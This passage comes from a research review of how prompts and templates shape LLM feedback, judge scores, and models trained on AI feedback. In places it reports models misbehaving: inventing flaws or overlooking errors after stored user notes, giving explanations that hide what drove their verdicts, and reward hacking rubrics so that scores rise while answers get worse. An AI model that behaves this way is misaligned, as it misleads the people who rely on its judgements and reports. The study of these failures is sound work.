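Suppose an instructor praises one paragraph and asks for more detail in another. A model that does the reverse has the same mix of praise and requests, so its divergence is 0, but none of its points match the instructor's, so its $F_1$ is also 0. A model that asks for more detail in both paragraphs, including the detail the instructor wanted in the second, has a different mix but matches one of the instructor's points, so its divergence is 0.31 and its $F_1$ is 0.50.

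Three models appear in both studies, though the studies label the size of Qwen2.5 slightly differently. The table compares results from one-point prompts that include a rubric but no examples, on paragraphs with a single instructor comment.

| Model | $F_1$ without categories | $F_1$ with categories | Divergence without categories | Divergence with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.217 | 0.290 | 0.162 | 0.243 |
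| Mistral 7B | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.245 |
| Qwen2.5 70B/72B | 0.322 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.268 |

For Llama and Qwen, naming the categories improved the match between points but worsened the mix. For Mistral 7B, it improved both. The prompts are not identical, because Almousa and colleagues also told the models which draft they were reading and included any earlier feedback. Applying both measures to the same comments would remove this uncertainty.

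A student would probably care more about the match between points, because the comment needs to fit the paragraph. The mix matters more to someone planning a whole course, because requests for elaboration on half of all paragraphs will become repetitive even if each one is sensible.

Telling the models which draft they were reading changed their feedback, but often in the wrong direction. In the composition course, comments on mistakes rose from 11% of the instructor's feedback on first drafts to 24% on revisions, then fell to 3% on final drafts, when 85% of the instructor's comments were praise. Gemini's comments on mistakes fell from 27% to 12% of its feedback and then rose to 34%, while Mistral 24B's fell from 40% to 25% and then rose to 38%.

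Almousa and colleagues describe Mistral 24B as the closest to the instructor's behaviour because the shares of three feedback types in its comments changed significantly between drafts. But their test counts a significant change in either direction, so it shows that the models reacted to the draft stage or the earlier feedback, not that they adapted as the instructor did. The instructor's pattern may also be personal, since one person taught both composition classes.

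### Asking for an expert's review

A prompt can also ask for better judgement instead of a particular type of comment. Yang, Thelwall and He tested this in *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), using papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Gemma 3 27B reviewed 600 papers, divided equally among accepted, rejected and withdrawn, using two prompts. The baseline prompt followed the conference's usual instructions. The "expert" prompt kept the same output structure but put more emphasis on the importance of the research, whether the evidence supports the claims, and alternative explanations.

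The researchers split the reviews into individual weaknesses and questions, then had Gemma label each one using five schemes, most of them from educational research. The table shows the averages for the main measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Human | Baseline prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-order critique | Share of weaknesses about ideas, significance or limitations | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
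| Argument depth | How fully the reviewer supports a criticism, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Question depth | How far questions ask for explanations, not details | 2.28 | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| Complexity | How far questions connect several parts of the paper | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Revision guidance | Share of questions that point to an improvement | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

A weakness gets the argument-depth score of the highest-scoring element it contains: 1 for a bare claim, 2 for cited evidence, 3 for an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, 4 for background support, and 5 for dealing with a counterargument.

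To test whether the expert prompt made a review more like a human one, Yang and colleagues calculated

$$\text{gap reduction}=|B-H|-|E-H|,$$

where $H$, $B$ and $E$ are the values for the human, baseline and expert reviews of the same paper. A positive result means that the expert prompt brought the review closer to the human ones. The averages in the table illustrate the difference. For high-order critique, the gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.04. For argument depth, it grew from about 0.18 to 1.38, because Gemma already argued more explicitly than the human reviewers and the expert prompt took it much further.

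The researchers call movement towards the human reviews "substantive convergence". They call it "formal amplification" when features associated with expertise increase but move the model further from real experts. For example, weaknesses that both concerned high-order matters and came with explicit reasoning made up 9% of the human reviewers' weaknesses, 12% of Gemma's under the baseline prompt and 38% under the expert prompt. Meanwhile, Gemma's questions gave less guidance on how to improve the paper.

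With the expert prompt, Gemma changed how it argued much more than what it criticised. Its reasoning became more explicit, as one would expect from a prompt that stressed the links between claims, methods and evidence. The prompt also stressed the importance and contribution of the research, but the share of weaknesses about such matters rose by only three percentage points.

Some of the increase in argument depth may come from how Gemma divided its comments. It listed about 7.6 weaknesses per paper under the expert prompt, compared with 13.5 under the baseline prompt across the full set of papers. If it combined a claim and its reasons into one longer point instead of making several short ones, the average depth would rise even with the same reasoning.

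The labels are also least reliable where the effect is largest. Gemma's labels for whether a criticism included explicit reasoning matched human labels for only 65% of the 150 weaknesses checked, compared with 89% for Qwen3 32B. Random errors are unlikely to produce an increase from 1.77 to 2.96, but Gemma might overrate arguments written in its own style, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

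Other studies suggest that models' default priorities in peer review differ from people's. Nearly all of the 12 models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) criticised clarity less often than human reviewers did. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that people criticise a lack of novelty more than models do, while Gemini models concentrate on methods. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models criticised weak experimental comparisons more often than people did, and missing analysis of computing costs less often. A prompt that only asks for an expert review doesn't specify which of these priorities to change.

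### When a request about tone changes the substance

Some prompts ask the model to be severe, such as one in *Beyond Rating* (2026) that tells it to be a "strict and tough" reviewer and suppress its tendency to encourage. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) found that such an instruction can lower scores without changing the ranking of papers much. In a written critique, however, a harsher reviewer also has to find something to criticise.

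*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong with recent models. A user told an Anthropic model about a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as failing an exam after receiving reassurance instead of corrections. The model could save a note for later conversations. It then evaluated 40 sound arguments in a new conversation with that note loaded.

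Without notes, the five models wrongly claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With notes, the rate rose to 60% for Claude Opus 4.7, 54% for Claude Fable 5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 5. Forty arguments are too few for precise rates, but the increases are far too large to be noise.

Notes from users who had asked for kindness instead led the models to miss more errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%, and Opus 4.7 missed them in 22%, up from 16%. These users had asked for kindness after a painful event such as losing a pet or a job, and had not asked for lenient marking.

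The models often turned the request into a rule for judging the user's work. About 92% of the notes from users who wanted rigour contained such a rule, compared with about 48% of the notes from users who wanted kindness. A direct request for tone in the feedback prompt might have a smaller effect, because its scope would be clearer. Still, the experiment shows that a model may treat a preference about how to deliver criticism as a reason to find more or fewer faults.

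### Describing the student instead of the feedback

A prompt can change a critique without mentioning the feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. The researchers then kept the essay the same but added one sentence about the student, such as that the student was Black, unmotivated, or learning English.

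To find the words that changed most, they compared the odds of each word appearing in feedback written with and without a given description. For some descriptions, they compared against the opposite instead, such as "motivated" for "unmotivated" or "White" for "Black". They adjusted the odds so that rare words would not dominate by chance, removed words about the essay topic, and kept the 20 most distinctive words that were significant for more than one model.

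They then calculated what share of the words in each piece of feedback came from that list, excluding very common words and words about the topic. The table shows this share for the basic prompt and for the prompt with the description added.

| Description of the student | Some words that became more common | Some words that became less common | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below academic standards | spelling, error, proofread | compelling, nuanced, potential | 10.6% | 13.0% |
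| English language learner | spelling, verb, tense | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Has a learning disability | try, easier, shorter | analysis, argument, reasoning | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | let's, love, interesting | rephrasing, grammatical, nuanced | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | powerful, great, systemic | evidence, unclear, grammar | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | specific, data, claim | 6.1% | 6.7% |

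The share of marked words rose by 78% for students described as English language learners and by about 180% for students described as Black. The second increase is half as large in percentage points, but larger in relative terms because these words were rare to begin with.

These figures are better evidence of how large the change was than of whether there was one. Tan and colleagues chose words that were more common in feedback for the described student, then measured their frequency in the same feedback, so some increase was inevitable. Stronger evidence of a change is that the same words recurred across models and form recognisable patterns. GPT-4o, for example, told a student described as Asian that capitalising "I" would show self-respect. Mentioning any race also had some effect, since describing the student as White raised the share of words associated with Black students by 34%.

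The researchers conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. The word lists fit this conclusion, but word counts measure praise and criticism only indirectly. Splitting the comments into points, as Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues did, would show how many of the essay's real problems each version of the feedback left out.

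Whether a change in feedback is an error depends on the description of the student. The prompt's instructions were to address the student's needs, so it may be reasonable to explain a verb tense more fully to someone who is learning English. Saying less about the argument is harder to justify, because the essay's reasoning is the same. There is no obvious reason for the feedback to change with the student's race.

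The newest models in this study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. Names associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. But school software may automatically pass student records to a model, and a teacher reading the comments might not know that the prompt included a description of the student.

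### Why form is easier to control than priorities

Models follow direct instructions about number and format well. With the one-point prompt that included a rubric and categories, GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5 72B each made 1.1 points per paragraph. Smaller models were less exact, with 1.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4 for Mistral 7B. Limiting the number of points also shortens the feedback, but the experiments counted points, not words, so they don't show how closely models keep to a set length.

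A sentence about the student or a note about an old exam can greatly change a critique's priorities, but it is hard to move them towards a particular target. The categories made most models' mix of comments less like the instructors', the draft stage moved comments on mistakes in the opposite direction from the instructor's, and the expert prompt had little effect on what Gemma criticised.

However, most of these prompts only hinted at the researchers' priorities. They named types of feedback without ranking them, or asked for expertise without explaining what an expert would consider most important. UltraFeedback's critique template also names four qualities without ranking them. Models might follow a direct instruction much better, such as one to comment on the argument before the grammar and to give a strong paragraph only praise.

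A fair test would also need to measure how closely two instructors agree. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues give no score for a second instructor commenting on the same paragraphs, so it is unclear how far a score of 0.4 falls below human agreement. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research on peer review in which GPT-4's comments sometimes overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' did with each other. If two writing instructors also choose different points, no general prompt could match both of them, and each would have to tell the model what to look for.

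## Does it matter whether the critique or the score comes first?

*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) found that models gave conversations different scores depending on whether the prompt asked for the critique or the score first. It suggests that this happens because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. A model that writes the critique first can base the score on the faults it has just described. If the score comes first, the critique can't affect it, and the model may write the critique to fit the score.

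Writing the critique first does not guarantee a better score. If $x$ is the work, $c$ a possible critique and $s$ the score, then

$$P(s\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,c),$$

so the score depends on which critique the model happens to write. Suppose a model mentions an essay's weak conclusion in 60% of its critiques. It gives the essay a 3 in 90% of those cases, but in only 20% of the others. The overall chance of a 3 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A perceptive critique can improve the score, but a mistaken one can mislead it, and differences between critiques add noise.

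*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows how one answer may affect the next. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated explanations of why a request had been denied. A single prompt asked whether the reasons were true, whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The researchers measured how well each rating separated good advice from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Luna answered each question in a separate prompt instead, the figure for overall quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while the figure for the approval question hardly changed. Luna had probably based its overall rating in the single prompt partly on its previous answer, although just reading the other questions could have had the same effect.

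### Scoring essays and writing feedback together

*Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) tested both orders on a collection of 12,980 school essays from eight assignments. Two people had scored each essay. The researchers used Mistral-7B, a small and now old model. For each order, they tried four paraphrases of the instructions and four framings, three of which gave the model a role such as teacher's assistant. They reported the combination that had worked best on separate essays.

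The table shows agreement with the human scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Feedback" advises the student, while an "explanation" justifies the score.

| Order | Agreement | Essays without a usable score |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.529 | 1 |
| Score, then feedback | 0.517 | 1 |
| Feedback, then score | 0.527 | 16 |
| Analysis, then feedback, then score | 0.533 | 37 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.513 | 0 |
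| Explanation, then score | 0.533 | 2 |

(The paper's text gives the best result as 0.553, but the results for the eight assignments average 0.533.)

Putting the explanation before the score instead of after it raised agreement by 0.020, but the gain over asking for a score alone was only 0.004. The two score-first prompts did worse than the score-only prompt. The model had not yet written any feedback or explanation when it gave those scores, so the loss must come from the instructions or from chance. The prompts for feedback and explanations also contained the rubric, while the score-only prompt gave just the range of scores, so they differed from it in more than order.

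The order had much larger effects on some individual assignments than on average. Moving the feedback before the score raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.622 on one assignment and lowered it from 0.510 to 0.388 on another. Other prompt choices changed average agreement at least as much as the order did. Telling the model that it belonged to an educational research team raised average agreement from 0.480 to 0.509, and adding one scored example to the score-then-feedback prompt raised it from 0.517 to 0.540.

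To see whether scoring affected the feedback, Stahl and colleagues had 12 people with advanced English rate 24 pieces of feedback, all on essays from the same assignment. Feedback from a prompt that didn't mention scoring got the highest average rating on all five questions, including clarity and overall helpfulness. For example, it averaged 5.75 out of 7 on suitability for the students' age, compared with 5.21 when the prompt asked for a score afterwards and 4.83 when it also asked for an analysis first.

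In all three cases the feedback came before any score, so the score itself could not have made the feedback worse. The request for a score may have made the model write more like an examiner, or the gap may be due to chance, given so few texts. People did not rate any score-first feedback. Mistral rated its own feedback 8.04 out of 10 when the score came first, 8.27 when the feedback came first, and 8.96 for feedback alone. Its ratings correlated moderately with the human ones (0.61 for overall helpfulness), but the difference between the two orders is small.

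### Giving the model a score to explain

The score can also come from a separate model. In *LLM-as-a-tutor in EFL Writing Education*, Han, Yoo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write feedback on essays by people learning English. One prompt contained the rubric, the assignment and the essay. The other added an essay-scoring model's scores for content, organisation and language, with an instruction to write feedback "according to the provided score".

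Twenty-one English-education experts, all with Korean teaching certificates, rated the feedback. They preferred the score-based version in 74% of their ratings and the ordinary version in 12.5%, though agreement among them was only modest. They also found the score-based feedback more accurate, relevant and helpful. It was shorter, at 70 tokens instead of 79, and contained less general praise. Its level of detail was more even across the three criteria but not always higher, with average ratings from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.2 to 5.3 for the ordinary feedback.

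In one example, an essay had a language score of 2.5 out of 5. Without the score, GPT-3.5 praised the essay's sophisticated vocabulary and correct spelling. With the score, it pointed out awkward phrasing and the misspelling "nowdays". The low score seems to have counteracted the model's tendency to praise, and in this case the criticism was justified.

The experiment did not include false scores, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 would also have found faults in a good essay if it were given a falsely low score. After using the feedback, thirty-three learners reported more confidence in their essays and a better understanding of the criteria. But they assessed their own progress and received only score-based feedback, so their answers do not show that it taught them more than ordinary feedback would have.

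*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to test the effect of misleading scores. A judge scores an answer from 0 to 5 using one of three prompts. The first includes no history, the second includes a note that the answer is a revision, and the third includes that note and a random earlier score below the pass mark. Because the earlier score is random, the judge should ignore it. The paper concludes that earlier scores make later ones less independent. However, the third prompt also includes the attempt number, so it does not completely isolate the effect of the score. The same design would work for critiques if researchers counted the faults the judge lists instead of comparing the new scores.

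### Verdict first in recent judges

Early studies favoured writing the reasons before the score. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), this order did better on 85% of the measures, and when the score came first, it did not always match the reasons that followed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found almost the reverse. Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, giving the critique first, the verdict first or the verdict alone. Measured against the majority vote of three larger models, verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, their critiques also supported their verdicts more often than those of critique-first judges did. However, verdict-first judges were more lenient. They recognised more of the criteria that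 an answer met but also wrongly passed more of those it failed.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the judges' verdicts. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the best or joint-best model was trained on verdicts given before the critique. The advantage was clearest with Qwen, the smaller judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it.

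Another possible reason for the smaller effect on GPT-OSS-20B is that it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. It may reach a verdict during that reasoning, in which case the order of the critique and the score in the prompt mostly affects presentation. Prompt order should matter more for models like Qwen2.5-3B that reply immediately.

Asking for the score first can also save money. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge to rate short texts from 0 to 2. The judge's scores agreed better with human ratings when the explanation came after the score. Since the researchers needed only the scores, the judge could stop after about 10 tokens instead of 150.

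### When does an explanation improve the score?

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, putting the reasoning before the score helped most when the prompt gave the judge little guidance. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's average scores over five runs and human scores.

| Guidance in the prompt | Score only | Reasoning before the score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
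| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning made almost no difference when the prompt included criteria, but without them it raised the correlation and made the repeated scores more alike. The judge may use the reasoning to work out criteria that the prompt leaves out, although the experiment doesn't test this. Reasoning can also help when the criteria are clear. On a second collection, designed to expose judges' biases, GPT-4o had criteria but no reference answer, and reasoning raised the consistency of its repeated scores from 0.65 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

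Reasoning also seems to make judges less likely to favour their own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often judges preferred their own answer when it was the worse one. The averages below cover comparisons with seven other models. The model in the last column was made by training the one in the first column to reason at length.

| Judge | No reasoning | Reasoning in the reply | Related reasoning model |
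|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

Reasoning often makes small judges more accurate as well. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that reasoning raised the average score on a multilingual test from 75.6 to 84.5.

More reasoning does not necessarily bring more improvement. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models checked 600 answers to very difficult questions. Switching between low and medium reasoning effort changed accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points and had no significant effect on leniency. But the prompt included the correct answer, which makes reasoning less necessary, and all the judges reasoned to some extent. The result is therefore evidence against using extra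 reasoning on an easy task, not against reasoning altogether. When judges must check 57 rules, even requiring a written verdict on each can make some of them less consistent.

A judge may also repeat its verdicts more reliably if it doesn't explain them. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 difficult requests under several sets of instructions, all at temperature zero. A rerun changed the result on 21.2% of requests with the benchmark's usual instructions, which ask for reasoning first, and on 5.6% with a prompt that asked only for the verdict.

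The second prompt also dropped instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. Two other prompts compare more cleanly, because both put accuracy first and neither asked for a reference answer. Reruns changed 19.3% of results with reasoning and 2.0% without it. This fits the formula above, since a long explanation has many points where a small variation can lead the judge to a different result.

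The more repeatable verdicts were not necessarily better. Under the usual criteria, removing the reasoning raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the two verdicts, so a judge that always chose the first answer would produce a tie every time, including on reruns. Some of the extra ties could therefore come from a bias towards one position instead of a judgement that the answers were equally good.

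*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on clear-cut pairs. On harder pairs, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few strong ones, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved. The paper measures consistency differently from Yorke's rerun test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

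### Does the critique give the real reasons for the score?

A critique can fit a score without explaining how the model chose it. Zhang and colleagues found that critiques matched scores better when the judge gave its verdict first, which is what one would expect if the critique were written to justify the score. A sensible critique also doesn't show that the score is right. In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025), some of the model's explanations made sense even when its score for a student's answer differed from a person's. When the two scores matched, 96% of the explanations fitted the rubric in one collection and 76% in another.

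*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested whether judges' explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the verdict. Testing this requires changing something that should not affect the verdict, then checking whether the verdict and the explanation change.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models as judges. In most of the tests, a judge compared two summaries with the same content in different words, both written by one language model. The researchers then added labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older method. The judges' explanations changed considerably even when their verdicts didn't. If a judge had kept its verdict for the same reasons, its explanation should have changed little.

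The size of that change is unclear. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. Their formula is $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the similarity between two texts, so these distances imply similarities of −0.50 to −0.62. Similarities that low would be surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

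The researchers also showed each judge false labels and then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed. They then tried a prompt that made the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, and base its scores only on those notes. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed to between 5% and 22%.

Part of the improvement could come from ties, which are the sensible verdict when two summaries have the same content. Without labels, judges almost never declared a tie under the ordinary prompt, but did so in 82% to 94% of cases when they used fixed notes. But ties probably don't explain all of the improvement. A third prompt named the criteria without fixing any notes and produced ties in 71% to 84% of cases, yet 76% to 82% of its verdicts still changed when the labels changed. Fixing the evidence before the verdict therefore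 looks more useful than just asking for reasons, at least for small models judging summaries.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) provides a more direct test by inserting a thought into a model's reasoning that leads it to leave something out of its answer, then asking the model why it left that out. A second model classifies the reply as admitting the influence, inventing another reason or avoiding the question. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models' explanations tended not to acknowledge them. The test used general question-answering models, not judges. An equivalent test for a judge would insert a false criticism before the score, check whether the score falls, and then ask the judge to explain the score.

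## What does the choice of template do to models trained on the feedback?

The judge's template indirectly affects a model trained on AI feedback, through the judge's labels (scores or preferences) or critiques. In the usual method, as Melikidze and colleagues describe it, a judge scores several answers to the same question, and a program pairs a better answer with a worse one. Developers can train a reward model on these pairs, then use reinforcement learning to make the new model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Or they can train the new model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. The chat models Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 all learned from preference data of this general kind.

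Developers can also use the judge's scores as rewards without making pairs, or use critiques to reward some passages of an answer and penalise others. A template's effect on the feedback can shrink, grow or disappear by the time the model is trained, so a change in the labels does not prove that the trained model changed.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Random errors in the labels partly average out, because a model learns from thousands of examples and the errors point in different directions. Suppose people prefer one kind of answer to another with probability $p$, and the judge gives the wrong label in a random share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The judge then prefers the first kind with probability

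$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\frac{1}{2}+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, then $p'$ is 0.62. The preference is weaker but in the same direction, so a reward model can still learn it with enough data. It needs about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many examples, because the distance from one half has shrunk to 60% of its original size.

More data does not correct a consistent bias. If a template leads the judge to favour long answers, the trained model learns to write long answers, and a larger dataset teaches this more reliably. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly warns that bias in the judge can distort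 the goal of training. A judge's consistency across repeated runs is therefore a poor guide to its value for training.

Some consistent shifts in scores do no harm. Many rubric experiments use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and each answer's score is compared with the group's average. If a harsher wording changes three scores from 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2 and 3, the differences from the average are still −1, 0 and 1, so the model learns the same thing. If all three scores fall to 1, the model learns nothing from that question, so Zhang and colleagues count how often every answer in a group gets the same reward. A template biases the training only if it changes the scores of some kinds of answers more than others.

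The judge can add its own bias. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and the model trained on its scores hit the length limit more often than models trained with other judges on the same rubrics. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge, and the trained models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, a spread comparable to the gain from training. Comparing templates across studies that use different judges would therefore be misleading.

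### Early comparisons of labelling prompts

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 pick the better of two summaries or chatbot replies and compared its choices with people's. For summaries, the short instructions only asked which one was better. The detailed instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, so they changed the criteria as well as the wording. The table shows how often PaLM 2's choices matched people's.

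| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

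No prompt was best for all three tasks, and most of the differences were small. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 examples, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Including examples in the prompt helped only with harmlessness. Including eight with the detailed instructions lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

To test whether such differences matter for training, Lee and colleagues trained two summarising models, one on labels from the short prompt and the other on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning.

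| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels' agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's agreement with people | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| How often people preferred the trained model's summary | 41% | 59% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 45% | 55% |

This is direct evidence that the labelling prompt can change the trained model, but it comes from one training run per prompt, and two runs with the same prompt might also differ. The researchers picked each final model from four candidates, partly by reading a dozen examples, which adds chance variation. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the detailed criteria from that of the reasoning.

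The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels agreed with people more often but produced the worse summariser. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect its usefulness for training. This limits what we can conclude from UltraFeedback's comparison of criterion averages and overall scores, which measured only the reward models.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a much larger effect on the labels. In their method, a model writes answers, judges them and then trains on its own judgements. With their template, the judge adds points one at a time, up to five. The first is for relevance and the last is for an expert answer that fits the question perfectly. An older template, which they tested for comparison, describes five grades and has the judge pick one. Llama 2 70B, after some training on human-written answers,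 ranked pairs of answers the same way people did 65.1% of the time with the additive template and 26.6% with the older one.

Guessing would be right half the time, so 26.6% is surprisingly low. Ties may explain part of it, since a tie cannot match a human ranking and this model tended to give most answers the same score. But its scores also correlated negatively with the human rankings (−0.18, compared with 0.25 for the additive template), so it must have reversed some of them. The two templates mention similar qualities, which suggests the way they present the scale made much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues think the additive template helps because it breaks the judgement into smaller parts.

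The researchers used only the additive template for training, so the experiment doesn't show how the other template would have affected the model. Over two rounds of self-training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The average length of its answers also more than doubled, although the template reserves the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information". GPT-4 judged the comparison and may have favoured longer answers, but the researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind evaluation.

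Another of their experiments shows how uninformative scores can make training less effective. The method pairs the highest-scoring of four answers with the lowest and discards the pair if their scores tie. A model that had not been trained to judge gave mostly 4s and sometimes ignored the required format, so the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 for a model that had. The model trained on the smaller set performed much worse. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reuses the additive template, so any bias in its wording could affect models from other research groups too.

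### Changing the criteria in a rubric

Newer methods use rubric verdicts as rewards, and several studies have changed the criteria and tested the resulting models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained on all the criteria scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, while one trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Rubrics also worked better when the model that wrote them had a reference answer. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so a model that has learned to cover many points has an advantage on it even if its answers are no better overall.

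More specific criteria don't always help. *ARES* (2026) compared general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, with criteria written for each question. The question-specific criteria led to better average results across benchmarks, but the general ones did better on HealthBench and WritingBench.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used both general and specific criteria to train a model that writes research plans. Judges preferred its plans to those of a model trained only on general criteria in 63.4% of comparisons, and to those of a model trained only on specific criteria in 69.1%. On feasibility, however, its plans won only 16.2% and 28.6% of comparisons, respectively. The overall win rates don't reflect this loss, which may occur because plans that meet more requirements are harder to carry out.

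Sometimes the template tells one model to write the rubrics that a judge then applies. *RULER* (2026), which trains models to draw images by writing code, replaced such a template with a stricter one that produced five criteria about structure and none about style. The trained model began to write the requested word inside its images, for example as a label, even though the rubric penalised this. Its score on a shared rubric fell to 0.536, a larger drop than when any one group of criteria was removed from the original rubric. The new template was both stricter and narrower, so it is unclear which change made the model worse.

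The rubrics can also deteriorate during training. In *EvoLM* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics is also being trained. The share of valid rubrics stayed at 99% when that model was rewarded for following the required format, but fell from over 85% to 23% in 1,000 steps without the reward.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without improving its answers, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three leading models compared medical answers from Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

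The researchers suggest that rubrics reward additions too much. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require checking whether a statement is true or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This pattern fits the explanation, but testing it directly would require training a model on rubrics with a different balance of the two types.

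The judge's errors made the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards, the three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit for a criterion that the answer only partly met, although the template told the judge to return "true" only if the answer met every part. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for the same problem by having a stronger judge regrade the answers every 20 training steps.

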